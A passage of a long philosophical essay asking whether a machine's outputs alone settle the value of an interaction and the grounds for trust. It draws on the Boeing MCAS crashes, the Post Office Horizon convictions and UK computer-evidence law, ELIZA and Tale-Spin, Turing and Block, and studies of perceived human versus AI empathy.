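The Ethiopian crew had information that neither Lion Air crew had. In November 2018 the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual, with a description of the repeated nose-down movements and an instruction to leave the switches at cutout. The crew discussed the switches and used them, but by then the stabilizer was already well out of position, and with the motor disconnected they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that someone reconnected the motor about half a minute before the crash. The pilots made two brief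 nose-up inputs, and then MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

The new text mentioned that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before they disconnected the motor. A pilot who knew that MCAS would wait five seconds after each trim input could have seen why this was worth doing first. The instruction to set the switches to cutout and leave them there did not by itself explain why.

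### Errors by crews and mechanics

The design was not solely to blame. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reported that the Indonesian final report listed nine contributing factors and that Boeing alone would not have caused the accident. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the aircraft's sensor was off by 21 degrees after a repair, and the investigators could not establish whether mechanics had tested it properly when they installed it.

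The captain who flew the aircraft the night before told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings. He did not report the runaway trim or the stick shaker, so the next crew took off without knowing about them. On the accident flight, the captain spent several minutes trimming back after each activation, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less. The Indonesian investigators also criticised how the two pilots communicated and used their checklists, and found similar weaknesses in their training records.

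The Ethiopian crew left the engines at take-off thrust, and the high speed made the trim wheel very hard to turn by hand. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. The NTSB believed that a crew could have recovered by managing the emergency properly with the procedures of the time.

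That is a serious case against the pilots, and it is stronger because one Lion Air crew landed safely. But none of the three crews, including that one, responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the pilots "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", and added that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' own actions. A crew can fly badly in an emergency even when the designer was wrong to rely on any crew to handle it well.

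How badly the pilots flew depends partly on what they could have known. A pilot has a duty to learn how the aircraft works, but can't learn about a function from a manual that leaves it out. By Degani and Heymann's test, the manual gave pilots an inadequate model because it left out something the aircraft could do. The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* quoted Soerjanto Tjahjono, the chairman of the Indonesian safety committee, who said that Lion Air's staff "were doing their job based on the information" they had. The missing information excuses the pilots for not understanding the trim movements, but it does not excuse the poor communication, which had nothing to do with MCAS.

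The Lion Air crews also didn't know that one of their aircraft's alerts didn't work. Boeing had designed it to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which the Lion Air aircraft didn't have. If the alert had come on during the earlier flight, the captain could have reported it, and the mechanics would have had a good reason to check the sensor.

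The NTSB wanted manufacturers to test how pilots respond to all the alerts that a fault can cause, and to develop tools that show pilots which action to take first. It did not ask for longer descriptions of MCAS in the cockpit. As with the message about unusual apartments, the pilots would see only the instruction, but engineers who understood the mechanism would have to write it.

### How a shortfall became a theft

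Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local post offices under contract. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon in their branches, a computer system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Staff entered every sale, payment and cash delivery, and Horizon used these entries to calculate how much money the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the screen showed a shortfall.

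A fault at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how a shortfall could arise without anyone losing a penny. A member of staff was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Suppose the branch had held £20,000 beforehand. A theft could have produced exactly the same shortfall:

| | Cash Horizon expects | Cash in the safe | Shortfall |
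|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery recorded four times, nothing stolen | £52,000 | £28,000 | £24,000 |
| Delivery recorded once, £24,000 stolen | £28,000 | £4,000 | £24,000 |

The Post Office generally treated a shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt. Horizon had no function for disputing the figure, and a branch could not go on trading normally until the accounts balanced. Some people paid out of their savings. Others recorded cash they did not have, hoping the error would correct itself. To an investigator this looked like a thief covering up, and it was itself an offence, false accounting. So a fault in the machine could lead an honest person to do something that counted as evidence against her.

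The Post Office investigated these cases and brought most of the prosecutions itself. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 sub-postmasters were reportedly convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* gives a figure of 736, which covers only people the Post Office prosecuted.

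The tenfold rise in convictions after Horizon was introduced should have made people suspect that the machine was faulty, and they could have noticed the rise without looking inside the machine. But Horizon could also have made it easier to catch thieves, and people could not tell from the statistics which explanation was true.

### What the High Court found

About 550 sub-postmasters took the Post Office to the High Court, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon. He found that bugs in both the original system and its 2010 replacement could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He concluded that the original system was not robust and that the replacement was better, though he had doubts about its early years.

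He also found that Fujitsu staff could add or change entries in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could do this. In the original system, an inserted entry could appear under the sub-postmaster's own user name, so a sub-postmaster who checked the records line by line might find a transaction in her name that she had never made.

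The Post Office's expert had argued that bugs were too rare to account for more than a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected his calculations. The argument would be weak even with good figures, because a low rate of faults means little unless it is compared with the rate of theft. If 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the computer gets 99.9% of the accounts right, it will still produce 120 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters steal from another 120 accounts in the same year, a shortfall is as likely to come from the computer as from theft.

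In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 former sub-postmasters. The Post Office had known of problems with Horizon and failed to disclose them, and the prosecutions had no proof that money was missing apart from Horizon's figures. The court upheld three other convictions because those cases did not depend on Horizon. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing the remaining Horizon convictions without examining them individually. This spared innocent people years of appeals, but it probably also cleared some who had stolen.

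### The same output from two causes

Boeing and the Post Office both mistakenly treated an output that could have several causes as if it had only one. Boeing expected a pilot to interpret a moving stabilizer as a runaway, whatever else was happening. The Post Office treated a shortfall as a loss for which the sub-postmaster was responsible.

Within weeks of the crashes, investigators could distinguish the machine's actions from the pilots' and knew that the pilots had been pulling against something, because the flight recorders logged automatic and manual trim inputs separately. Horizon's records were much less useful, since they could attribute Fujitsu's entries to the sub-postmaster. She needed evidence of where the entries had come from, which even a complete history of what appeared on her screen would not have provided.

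Evidence from outside the machine can sometimes show whether money was stolen or the machine was at fault. A delivery slip for £8,000 would have exposed the fault at Dalmellington, and £24,000 in a private bank account would be good evidence of theft. The three convictions that the Court of Appeal upheld also rested on other evidence. But when the only evidence is the figure on the screen, a court can't tell theft from a fault without learning how the machine produced that figure.

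The pilots and the sub-postmasters needed this knowledge at different times. Lion Air 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), and the crew had no time for a full explanation of MCAS during the flight. They needed to learn about it in training or receive a short, clear instruction when the fault occurred. A legal right to an explanation afterwards would not have helped them.

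Sub-postmasters usually had months before a trial and could take a week to read a document without endangering anyone. But they lacked access to the fault logs and the people who understood them, which were at Fujitsu. A sub-postmaster could not see from her own reports what had caused many kinds of shortfall. She could only say that she had not taken the money, and a thief would have said the same.

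In both cases the people who could see the mechanism were best placed to find the fault, but they also had reasons not to look for it. If an organisation keeps a machine's workings to itself and blames a user for the result, it seems fair to expect the organisation to rule out a machine fault first. English law has come closer to expecting the user to show that the machine was at fault.

### Presuming that the computer worked

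Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, quotes the classic form of the rule, under which a court assumes that a mechanical device was working properly at the time in question until somebody produces evidence that it was not. This rebuttable presumption also applies to computers.

The main argument for presuming that computers work properly is that proving it would be expensive and slow. A fraud trial can involve thousands of emails, bank records and phone messages that have each passed through several computers. If prosecutors had to prove that every computer was working, they would need experts in even the simplest case, and defendants could hold up trials by demanding proof that nobody seriously thought necessary. The government raised the concern about delay when it opened a review in 2025, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer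 evidence is always correct*. Computer Weekly reported that even the judge in the Horizon trial saw no simple replacement for the present rules.

The law was stricter until 1999. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. The Commission thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in the data people entered.

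That reasoning is another claim about outputs, namely that a faulty machine will look faulty. This is true of a garbled bank statement or Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, but a £24,000 shortfall looks like an ordinary business record. The Commission's other category is hardly better, because the repeated entry at Dalmellington looked like the user's mistake when the fault was in the software. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the Commission's conclusions incorrect and the presumption questionable from the start.

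Critics in the House of Lords have called the presumption unfair. In a debate in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti argued that it in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases. She said a lone defendant can't take on a large company, "let alone look in the black box" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The following month, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make that case without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament). A defendant needs evidence of a fault to challenge the computer, but has to examine the computer to get that evidence.

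The presumption was only part of the problem, because a stricter rule of evidence does little good if the people who know about the faults keep quiet. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, contested Horizon's reliability at her trial in 2010. The jury heard from her expert witness and from a Fujitsu engineer called by the prosecution about whether the system worked. It convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had been discussing a bug that affected dozens of branches, but nobody told her lawyers.

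The old section 69 might not have protected her either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the case of a woman convicted of shoplifting partly because the shop's till rolls showed no record of her purchases. A store detective had testified that the tills and their computer were working normally. The court held that this was enough and that the witness did not have to know how the computer worked. Similar evidence about Horizon from a Post Office manager might well have satisfied section 69, even though the jury would have learned almost nothing about bugs from it.

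### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice sought views through *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) between January and April of that year. EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explained to expert witnesses that the ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including the output of AI systems, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. The presumption would then still apply to a text message but not to a shortfall calculated by Horizon. A single Horizon entry is harder to classify, because it looks like a record of something the sub-postmaster did even if Fujitsu inserted it.

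In February 2026, Chakrabarti first proposed bringing back section 69. She withdrew that proposal and returned in March with a more limited one, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court found reliable. This answers much of the argument about cost, because prosecutors would have to prove reliability only where there was a real dispute. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot told the House that France, Germany and India all had stricter requirements, and that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. He also understood that the minister preferred to act through court rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too.

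The job then passed to the committee that writes those rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved a modest draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging people to comply with existing legal conditions for admitting evidence.

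Even that was left out of the next set of changes, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026). These rules, most of which took effect on 5 October, contain nothing on computer evidence and left the presumption in place. The United States has also been cautious. A proposed federal rule would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held it back for further study in its May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

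The Post Office is still contesting older cases. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran on separate computers and came on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the program had been faulty and some of the disks corrupted. The government has agreed to compensate Capture's users, but the Post Office was opposing the first of their appeals. The woman in one of the cases before the court has died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

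## Whether the same outputs always make the same interaction

Sub-postmasters needed to know how Horizon had produced a shortfall because they could lose their savings or their freedom over it. Readers usually have much less at stake in knowing where the words of a story or a friendly message came from. If a program writes exactly what a friend would have written, premise 2 implies that the reader has had the same interaction, and premise 3 implies that it was worth just as much.

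### Only what appears on stage

Brenda Laurel, who came to software design from the theatre, defended something close to this view in *Computers as Theatre* (1991). She wanted designers to think of using a program as taking part in a play, with the user as both actor and audience. An audience absorbed in the action doesn't think about the ropes and lighting boards that make it possible. *Performing the Interface* (Nyhoff, 2013) quotes her as saying that it should "not matter to the audience" who produces this technical "magic", or where. The web page *Graphic Design* describes one of her diagrams, in which people and programs share an oval like the beam of a spotlight, because "representation is all there is".

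Nyhoff objected that software is not backstage, because it sits between the user's hand and the screen. In his example, two rectangles in a document look identical but change differently when a user drags their corners, because the program has stored one as a grid of coloured dots and the other as a shape with a width, a height and an edge thickness. Nyhoff preferred drawing programs that show the user which kind of object each one is.

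The rectangles respond differently to the same input, so they aren't a counterexample to premise 2. They differ in what Dix calls hidden state, which a user can reveal by dragging a corner. Nyhoff's example is a reason to criticize designers who hide too much, but a defender of Laurel can add the missing information to the stage.

Theatre itself provides a harder case. Suppose an actor is really stabbed in the last scene, and the audience applauds a convincing death and goes home. Everything visible from the seats was the same as the night before, but hardly anyone would call the two evenings equally good, and the audience would be horrified to learn what they had applauded. Laurel was giving advice about software, which seldom hides anything so terrible. Still, people can care about what happens backstage even if they never find out.

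### ELIZA, Tale-Spin and SimCity

The digital media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin wanted critics to study how programs work as well as what they show. In his 2007 conference paper *Three Play Effects*, he described three ways a program's surface can relate to its workings. Computer scientists had already named one after the program ELIZA, and he named the other two after Tale-Spin and SimCity.

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, Doctor, imitates a therapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. It looks for a keyword, splits the sentence around it and puts some of the pieces into a stored pattern. A rule for "I need", for example, could take "I need a rest from my brother", change "my" to "your", and return "Why do you need a rest from your brother?" Many users concluded that such a program must be very complex, and some thought it could understand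 ordinary English, a mistake known as the Eliza effect.

The illusion fades as people play with ELIZA. A user who types "I need seventeen purple Tuesdays" will get an equally sympathetic question back, and after a few such experiments will have a fairly good idea of what the program does. In *EP 8.1*, part of a book draft he posted online, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) argued that the illusion can last only if the program severely limits what people may type. He mentioned an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about their problems. The answers were random, yet the students found sensible advice in them.

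Tale-Spin has the opposite problem, because it looks much simpler than it is. James Meehan finished this story generator in 1976. The person running it chooses some characters and answers questions about them, such as how kind they are. Tale-Spin then simulates the characters as they make plans to get what they want, and a companion program called Mumble puts some of the results into English.

In one story, a hungry bear, Arthur, asks a bird, George, where he can find honey. George believes that Arthur will trust any answer, so the program works out what would follow if Arthur came to believe that some honey existed. It draws four conclusions, then further conclusions from each of those, and finds nothing that would make George better or worse off. It therefore uses George's character to decide whether he answers. The person running the program has described George as somewhat kind, so he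 answers, and he invents a bee that has honey.

Mumble prints almost none of this. For a similar scene in another story, it printed only that "Wilma was inclined to lie to Tom". Wardrip-Fruin writes in *Reading Digital Literature* that the audience might as well have been reading the result of a random number. That is slightly too strong, since someone who ran hundreds of stories with different answers about kindness and trust could probably tell Tale-Spin from a random process. But Wardrip-Fruin (2008) is surely right in *EP 5.4* that choosing from Tale-Spin's menus would not reveal the characters' reasoning.

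Critics who relied on the printed stories also misunderstood what was wrong with them. In one famous example, a bear offers a bird a worm in return for information, has to ask the bird where to find a worm, offers another worm for that information, and so on without end. The critic Janet Murray blamed a plot structure that was too abstract, but Tale-Spin has no representation of plot. The story came from an unfinished version in which characters could resume a failed goal, which Meehan later corrected.

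George's lie was another fault, though a reader would just think that he was sly. The program had him answer out of kindness, but the part that chose the answer had no record of that reason, so it chose a lie.

None of this gives the ordinary reader a reason to like the stories more. The sentences are still dull after someone explains the planning behind them, though the explanation changes how much credit the program deserves. Critics and programmers were also interested in the mechanism because they wanted to explain the faults and learn from the design.

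The best example in favor of treating a machine as a black box is SimCity, the city-building game Will Wright released in 1989. Players lay out zones, roads and power plants, then watch some districts fill up while others stay empty. Maps of crime, pollution and traffic help them work out why. Wright said of the player that "a lot of what you're trying to do is reverse engineer the simulation". He gave people a familiar idea to start from, even a wrong one, and expected them to correct it as they played. Wardrip-Fruin uses the term "SimCity effect" for play that leads people to an accurate understanding of how a system works.

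Players learn all this from inputs and outputs. If somebody rewrote the game to calculate traffic differently but with the same results, players would learn the same things and enjoy it as much. They acquire a working model of the game's behaviour, though few of them could turn it into a program. They may also take it for a model of real cities. Jay Forrester's theories of urban growth partly inspired SimCity's rules, but playing the game can't show whether those theories are true.

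Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 1.3*, compared judging a program by its output to judging a mechanical model of the solar system by looking only at the planets. One model may have the Earth going round the Sun and another the Sun going round the Earth, yet both may put the planets in the right places today. They could even agree forever about where the planets appear in the sky. Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, gives the same directions from the Earth as the Copernican arrangement with the same orbits. A person could use either model to find Mars tonight, but would have to look at the gears to learn which theory its maker held.

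### Turing's case for conversation

When a program talks, we most want to know whether it thinks. Alan Turing argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that we should judge this by conversation. He found the question "Can machines think?" too vague and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room, then says which is the person. This setup hides their voices and appearances, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything, from chess to poetry.

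The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. The same is true of other people, yet we don't doubt that they think. We go by what they say and do, and Turing saw no reason to treat machines differently.

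Turing also imagined an examiner asking the author of a sonnet why it mentions a summer's day, and whether a spring day or a winter's day would do as well. Someone who had merely memorised some answers would soon run out of them. Teachers use oral examinations in this way to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. Turing treated success in the game as enough to show thinking, but he accepted that a machine might think in some very unhuman way and still lose.

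### Block's machine

An examiner can catch a parrot because it knows few answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked what would happen if a parrot knew every answer.

People can type only so fast, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers who store every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When the interrogator types a first remark, A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and types its next line, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C, and it continues this way, so it always has a sensible reply without working anything out.

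Block aimed the example at the theory that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible answers to whatever anyone says. His argument runs as follows:

- The machine has this capacity for the whole hour.
- The machine is not intelligent, because it only looks up what its programmers thought of. Block compared its intelligence to a toaster's.
- If intelligence were simply this capacity, nothing could have the capacity without being intelligent.

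It follows that the theory is false, and that whether an answer is intelligent depends partly on how the machine arrived at it.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Suppose the interrogator can choose from only 10,000 remarks at each turn, far fewer than in a real conversation, and the machine stores one reply for each possible sequence of remarks. After 20 turns it needs about 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

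Block replied that the theory he was attacking defines intelligence, and a definition has to fit every case that could exist without contradiction, even those the laws of physics rule out. A chemist who defines gold as any yellow metal can't defend the definition by pointing out that all the yellow metal in the shop is gold. Block's reply is good if Turing's test is a definition. But someone who uses the test only as evidence can accept his conclusion and lose very little, since the machines we meet are much smaller than the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber later argued that a long enough conversation and a realistic limit on the machine's size would together rule out a stored table. As with Moore's machines, the size limit has to be established from outside the conversation.

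One could also doubt the second step of Block's argument. Everyone agrees that a phone book isn't intelligent, but a table larger than the universe is so unlike a phone book that our reaction to it may be weak evidence. However, the procedure for using the table is the same at any size. A bigger table contains more of the programmers' work without requiring a new kind of operation.

Even if Block is right, he has not shown that premise 2 is false. His example needs two conversations that look the same from the outside, only one of them with an intelligent partner. It is a much larger version of the calculator that looks up its products, and it too concerns credit. Someone who asked the machine how to repair a bicycle would get a good answer, which would be worth the same whether or not the machine was intelligent. Someone who wanted to talk to a thinking being would have a complaint, though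 they might reasonably feel that they had been corresponding with the programmers, who had thought about each of their remarks in advance.

### Programs that people took for human

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two experiments in which separate groups of people played Turing's game with four programs. Each interrogator talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the program.

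| Program | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Jones and Bergen (2024) ran an earlier, simpler experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Each participant talked to either a person or a program and judged whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

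Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. With GPT-4.5, interrogators were right 27% of the time. Even with ELIZA, which understands nothing, they were right 77% of the time, so Turing's figure is not demanding.

The results also show that a program's score on this test is poor evidence of how it works. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a large language model that can write working code and explain a sonnet. In the earlier study, participants based their judgements more on style and on social and emotional qualities than on intelligence in the usual sense. A program that gives short, casual replies may seem more human than one that answers every question thoroughly.

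Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of the games. If they couldn't tell it from a person, they would have chosen each about half the time. Reversing every decision would have made them right in 73% of the games. So the conversations did differ in some way that interrogators noticed, but they mistook the difference for a sign of humanity. The 73% is therefore not evidence that GPT-4.5's outputs matched a person's. LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from an even split, which fits much better with the idea that people couldn't tell.

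We can be sure that neither program is Block's machine, though we can't tell this from their replies. The version of LLaMa in the test consists of 405 billion numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is far too little to store every sensible five-minute conversation, so the programs must put together at least some of their replies as they go. We can't tell from the interrogators' guesses whether the way they do this deserves to be called thinking.

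### The same words from a person or a machine

Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their partners was a program. Outside such games, people usually have some belief about whom or what they are talking to, and experimenters can change that belief without changing the words.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while a reply was supposedly being written. Some believed an AI would reply, and others believed another participant would. An AI wrote all the replies, following the same instructions for both groups. People who thought a person had written to them rated the reply as more empathic and supportive. Across the studies, they also reported more positive feelings and fewer negative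 ones.

The difference in empathy ratings in that first study was 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study as a class project with a different AI model and 272 usable participants, and found a somewhat larger difference of 0.47. The effect was clear in ratings of the emotional warmth and concern to help that the replies expressed. It was smaller and not statistically significant in ratings of how much understanding of the person they seemed to show.

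People judge medical advice in a similar way. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic and less reliable if they thought AI had written it or helped to write it, but they found it just as comprehensible. This makes sense if people use the authorship label as evidence. Readers can see whether a paragraph is clear, but they can't see whether the author checked the facts, so they rely on what they believe about the author.

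None of these experiments contradicts premise 2. The label reaches the person along with the words, so it is part of the output, and the two groups received different outputs. A test of premise 2 would have to keep the words and the label the same and change only the real author. But then both groups would see the same thing, and any difference in their ratings could only be due to chance.

Rubin and colleagues have one result in which the label was the same but people's beliefs differed. Among people who all believed that a person was replying, those who suspected that the person had used AI found the reply less empathic. This doesn't refute premise 2 either, because an interaction depends on the person as well as the machine, and these were different people. It is also unclear whether the suspicion came before the judgment about empathy, since a reply that struck someone as stiff would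 give them a reason to suspect AI.

So someone who treats the machine as a black box can say that a person's beliefs about the mechanism are part of the interaction, while the mechanism itself is not. This is correct, but anyone judging the interaction then has to consider what the person believes about the machine's inner workings, and a natural next question is whether those beliefs are true.

### A belief and its truth

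Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied the real author as well as the label. They took 65 questions that patients had posted on an online forum, each with a physician's reply and a chatbot's. Each of their 1,454 participants imagined being the patient, read one reply and rated it from 1 to 5. Half of the labels they used were false. The average ratings for empathy were:

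| Who wrote the reply | Readers thought it was a chatbot | Readers thought it was a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Believing that a physician had written a reply raised its rating by 0.35 points if the chatbot had written it and 0.25 if a physician had. Who actually wrote the reply mattered much more. The chatbot's replies scored about 1 point higher whatever people believed, and this difference came from the words. Assistants who didn't know who had written the replies found more reassurance and validation in the chatbot's, and found the physicians' much more hurried.

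Whether the label was true made almost no difference to the ratings in the table. The two averages with true labels, 3.30 and 2.58, have a mean of 2.94, and the two with false labels, 2.33 and 3.65, have a mean of 2.99. We should expect this, since readers could not see whether a label was true.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than they look. Ruben and colleagues excluded more than 1,000 people, including those who could not say afterwards who had supposedly written the reply. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the exclusions removed more people from one group, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

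The highest rating in the table went to a chatbot's reply presented as a physician's. If ratings measured the full value of an exchange, a clinic should have a chatbot write to its patients and sign the letters with a doctor's name. Most people would object to this even if patients never found out.

A defender of premise 3 has several answers. Patients might discover the lie, and their distress would then count against it. Others would hear about it and stop believing the names on their own letters. A doctor who has read about a patient's symptoms may remember them at the next appointment, so the real doctor and the chatbot differ in what they will do later. These facts about behaviour over a longer period explain much of why we dislike the lie, without appeal to inner workings. They don't explain all of it, because many of us would still think the clinic had wronged a patient who moved away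 the next day and never learned the truth.

Robert Nozick tested a more general form of this intuition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do these things, not just experience doing them. If that is right, a person can lose something without noticing. But people may refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. In some versions of the story, about half preferred to stay.

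People's choices between real and artificial sympathy are similarly mixed. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between human and AI replies, which were truthfully labelled. In the first of four studies, 152 people imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN", with replies written by students, or one marked "AI", with replies written by ChatGPT. They chose the human deck more often, but gave the AI replies higher ratings when they chose those. Wenger and colleagues found the same in later studies, including one with replies by trained crisis responders and another that used participants' own experiences.

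The ratings are uncertain evidence because people rated only the replies they had chosen, and those who picked the AI deck may have been better disposed towards it. The choices are harder to explain if people want only the best words. Some may have expected little from an AI, but after several rounds they had seen what it could do. Others presumably wanted a person to have thought about their situation, if only for a minute. For them, a human label describes something that happened outside the exchange, and if it is false, they have not received what they chose, however comforting the reply.

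Not everyone wants this. Some recipients may care only about feeling understood, in which case premise 3 holds for them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they thought they were talking to a person or an AI. It also describes a study in which replies were accurately labelled and people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans. The AI's replies seemed worse with an accurate label than they would have if labelled as human, but no worse than replies from real people.

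## Whether a good record is enough to justify trust

Someone who felt understood by a chatbot last night may ask it this morning whether she can stop taking a medicine. If she only wanted comfort last night, she already has it, but she has to act on the medical advice before she can know whether it is right. She can judge the advice only by how well the chatbot has done before, for her and for other people.

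### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, and it doesn't always follow trust. An operator can trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes too long. A driver who distrusts a navigation app may follow it anyway because he has no map. Lee and See equate a machine's trustworthiness with its capabilities.

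People can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their potential benefits.

Calibrated trust has to match how reliable a program is in the case at hand, not just on average. Suppose a program that reads X-rays is right for 96% of adults and 66% of children, and one patient in ten is a child. Overall, it is right 93% of the time. A doctor who is 93% confident in every result has the right level of confidence on average, but she trusts the program far too much when the patient is a child.

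Reliability is also only part of what people mean by trust. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, distinguishes performance trust, which concerns whether something is reliable and capable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. In one of Wood's examples, an AI system reliably guides weapons to enemy vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians. A system that strikes less reliably because its designers built in restraint may deserve less performance trust but more moral trust.

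Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. For a program that recommends doses of chemotherapy, these would be:

- Performance: what the program does and has done, such as how often its doses were right.
- Process: how it works, such as whether it calculates the dose from the patient's kidney function or from something that merely tends to go with it.
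- Purpose: why its designers built it, such as whether they meant it for children as well as adults.

Someone who treats the program as a black box has direct evidence only of its performance, though she may be able to infer something about its process from that, and the maker may tell her its purpose. Lee and See add that trust that rests on a single basis can be fragile, and that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. But this concerns how long trust lasts, and a person may be fully justified in trusting a machine on its record even if one bad result would shake her trust.

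### The argument from reliability

The case for trusting a machine on its record has three premises:

- Record: the machine has given good results in many observed cases.
- Similarity: the cases to come are like the observed ones in every way that affects the results.
- Entitlement: anyone with good reason to expect good results is justified in trusting the machine to give them.

If all three are true, a user can be justified in trusting a machine that nobody understands.

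Medicine provides the best support for this argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why. But some treatments with convincing explanations have failed. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A, which many expected to protect them, and more of them developed cancer than in the comparison group. A patient choosing between a well-tested drug that nobody understands and an untested one with an elegant theory should take the tested one.

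The worse a failure would be, the longer the record needs to be. If a machine has worked n times without failing, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n of the time, provided those n cases were a random sample of the ones it will be used on. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million uses without a failure. A large email provider's spam filter can process that many messages in a day, but a hospital that treats 500 cancer patients a year would need about 6,000 years to treat that many patients.

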